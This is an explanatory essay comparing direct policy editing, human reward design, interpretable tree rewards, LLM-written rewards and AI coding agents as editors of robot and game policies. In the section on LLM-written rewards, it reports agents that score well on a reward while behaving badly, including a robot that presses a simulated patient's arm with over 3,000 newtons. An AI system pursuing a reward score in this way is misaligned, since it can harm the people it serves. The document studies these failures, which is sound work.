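*MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) distilled robot navigation policies into decision trees and claims to have improved them by changing the trees directly, "without retraining". The researchers wrote their own procedures to find and change faulty nodes, and no users took part in the editing.

One robot tended to freeze near obstacles. The procedure looked for leaves that made the robot stop although nothing nearby was moving, and replaced the stop with a rotation. Changing 12 of the tree's 319 nodes reduced the share of trials with freezing from 100% to 5%. In another tree, changing 11 of 1,429 nodes reduced side-to-side swinging from 96% to 6%. The gains outdoors were much smaller, where changing one of 17 nodes reduced a measure of vibration from 0.53 to 0.48.

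The authors made good edits but did not compare the edited robots with a retrained one. The main results also omit how often the edited robots collided or reached their goals. These rates matter because a robot that turns on the spot may no longer count as frozen, even though it isn't moving toward its goal.

The paper measures efficiency as improvement per changed node, which is a poor measure of how long editing takes. Replacing 12 actions takes a minute, but writing a procedure that finds the right 12 could take days. Roth and colleagues assume that the developer has the trained policy but can't retrain it, for technical, legal or organizational reasons, so editing is the only option available, however long it takes.

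### How well do experts design rewards?

Changing the reward is harder than it looks, even for people who know reinforcement learning. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a tiny grid world. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Food and water were in different corners. The agent could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step.

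Participants defined the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. On average, they tried 4.1 different rewards. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each person's final reward. For 16 of the 30 people, that policy did worse at the real task than it should have in at least one layout of the grid.

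One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water forever, although the ranking looks sensible. The agent can collect 0.3 on most steps by standing there and drinking. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it arrives (1 − 0.9⁹), and it gets −1 for every step on the way back that it is both hungry and thirsty.

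Most participants ranked how good each situation was without working out how the rewards add up. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and no other reward, would have been correct. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but only one participant used it.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 people had overfitted their rewards, meaning that a reward they had tried and dropped did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly easy to meet. For someone who tried four rewards, there are nine chances to find a better one, because each of the three dropped rewards is compared with the final choice under three algorithms.

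A short rule solves the grid world: if thirsty, go to the water and drink, otherwise go to the food and eat. Most of these experts could probably have written that rule in a minute. Doing so would have avoided the mistake that half of them made, because someone writing a rule doesn't have to predict what will maximize a sum of rewards. This advantage is smaller in tasks where people can't say what the agent should do, such as moving each of a robot's joints to make it walk.

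People can also get help designing rewards. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a lunar-landing reward so that it agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. All 11 could see how their reward scored each clip, and six also saw a single number for the overall agreement. When there are no ties, this number is the agreements minus the disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so a reward that matches 12 of 15 choices gets 0.6.

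Agents trained on these six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (one-sided p = 0.042). Given the reported standard error of 0.20, one of those five people's rewards must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. People with the extra number also reported about 30% less mental workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Nobody trained an agent between adjustments because it would have taken too long, so participants didn't find out whether their reward worked until it was too late to change it.

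### A reward people can read

If the reward is a tree, a person can look for the fault in it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) learned such trees from people's choices between pairs of runs. Each leaf gives the reward for one step in a region, such as near the goal. Learning a tree took about 600 choices, or roughly an hour of a person's time.

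In one experiment, the researchers pooled the choices that 62 people made in a survey. The resulting rewards produced good agents for lunar landing and for balancing a pendulum, but not for a lava maze or for a simulated car that had to drive to a goal.

The researchers could see what had gone wrong from the tree, which gave the car 0.613 per step near the goal, but also 0.254 per step for staying level with its starting point and facing away from a distant goal. By these values, an episode in which the car reached the goal earned about 63 points, and one in which it faced away for all 200 steps earned about 51. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful runs in the training data had driven straight ahead, and the tree had learned to reward some of what those runs had in common.

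That diagnosis is convincing, but Bewley and Lecue made it themselves, and they didn't change the faulty leaves and train again. A readable reward makes a fault faster to find but doesn't shorten retraining. Someone could set 0.254 to zero in seconds, but would then have to wait for another training run to find out whether that helped, and the agent might exploit a different leaf.

In another experiment, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. The first lunar-landing reward favored being near the ground at any speed, so the craft crashed. A second run spread a similar amount of feedback over more of the training, and the new reward favored a slow descent. The fix required a second hour of feedback and a new training run.

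### When a language model writes the reward

Changing the reward no longer takes much human labor, because a language model can write several reward functions, train an agent on each, read the results and revise the best one. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model wrote eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button. After a million training steps each, the agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. When results vary this much, it makes sense to train many agents and keep the best one. A full search with the paper's own method takes 40 training runs.

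High scores don't guarantee that the agent does what people want. Among 67 policies for walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two authors who rated the videos found all nine unnatural. A robot scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters often couldn't judge such tasks well because video doesn't show force. A person therefore still has to check the result, using more information than a video provides.

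### AI agents as policy editors

Language models can also edit the policy itself. In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four AI coding agents a Python policy for each of 16 tasks. Each agent could change the code freely and test it in 128 episodes. The researchers scored the versions on hidden cases, then tested the best one on further cases the agent had never seen.

They also compared each submitted version with earlier ones. An edit is structural if it gives the code a new structure, whether or not the numbers also change, and numerical if it keeps the same structure. An edit succeeds if the new version beats every earlier one on the hidden cases. Five of the tasks, such as mazes with locked doors and driving from camera images, mostly require new components like memory or planning. The other 11 mostly require good settings for a simple controller.

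| Coding agent | Structural edits, machinery tasks | Structural edits, settings tasks | Numerical edits, settings tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41% of 37 | 38% of 48 | 61% of 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% of 31 | 26% of 123 | 21% of 58 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 10% of 39 | 25% of 100 | 25% of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3% of 132 | 30% of 112 | 38% of 21 |

The 41% and 48% success rates count any improvement, however small, and a poor first version is easy to improve, so they are not the chance of fixing a bug. The rates also don't track the final results very well. On the settings tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's edits succeeded more often than Claude Opus 4.7's, but its final policies were worse, averaging 0.67 against 0.83 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the best agent's score.

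The final policies are more impressive. The two best agents solved the locked-door mazes and drove the racing car well, with no gradient-based training by the researchers and in far fewer episodes than ordinary reinforcement learning needs. For that reason, Wang and colleagues left ordinary training out of the comparison, which also included no human editors. Newer models would probably do better.

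People usually argue for readable policies because a person can fix them without retraining. An AI agent can read the same code, and it can test a dozen changes in the time a person takes to understand the first condition. A new study should therefore include a group in which people describe the fault in a sentence and an AI agent makes the edit. If that group does as well in less time, there is little reason to ask people to edit thresholds by hand.

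People may still be better at deciding what the fault is. The coding agents had a reward to improve, but they would not have learned from any reward that a town had closed School Street to robots. Abbas and Seraj's AI editors also mostly failed when they had to diagnose the robot's faults themselves.

AI editing can also make a policy harder for the next person to change. On the machinery tasks, GPT-5.5's chosen programs averaged 30 functions and 68 branches, while the Pong program that Kohler and colleagues repaired with a one-word edit had six conditions.

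### Where the time goes

A person who edits a policy has to read it, find the fault, make the change and test it. Someone who retrains or changes the reward spends less time reading the policy, but needs computing time and has to check the resulting policy. Training one agent with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes in the grid world of Booth and colleagues, and hours in Mario.

Suppose each attempt takes time t and has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before. The first attempt always takes place, the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected time to a fix is therefore

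t + t(1 − p) + t(1 − p)² + … = t/p

Here is an illustration with invented numbers for the delivery robot:

| | Direct edit | Reward change |
|---|---|---|
| Person's time per attempt | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Training time per attempt | none | 6 hours |
| Chance of success | 40% | 60% |
| Expected time until it works | 30 minutes | about 10 hours |
| Expected working time for the person | 30 minutes | about 17 minutes |

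Editing works less often here but still finishes much sooner. On these figures, its expected wait would be shorter even if only one edit in 50 succeeded. But editing takes more of the owner's own time, and reading the program for the first time might add another 15 minutes. A study should report both the wait and the owner's time, since "faster" can refer to either.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate for Mario. Six of the eight reward-shaped agents fixed the two easier bugs, and training typically took about 6.2 hours, so the expected training time for those two is about 8 hours (6.2/0.75). None of the eight attempts fixed the coin bug, so the formula gives no useful estimate for it.

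Real attempts aren't independent. People learn from a failed edit, which raises their chances next time. They can also get stuck permanently because they have misunderstood the program or the policy lacks the feature they need. If 40% of people fix the fault on the first try and the rest never do, the average chance is still 40%, but nobody takes the expected 30 minutes.

Training runs can also happen in parallel. If each six-hour run has a 60% chance of producing a fix, three independent runs have a 94% chance of producing at least one in the same six hours. One person can't make three careful edits at once, but three copies of an AI agent can, and each might need only minutes.
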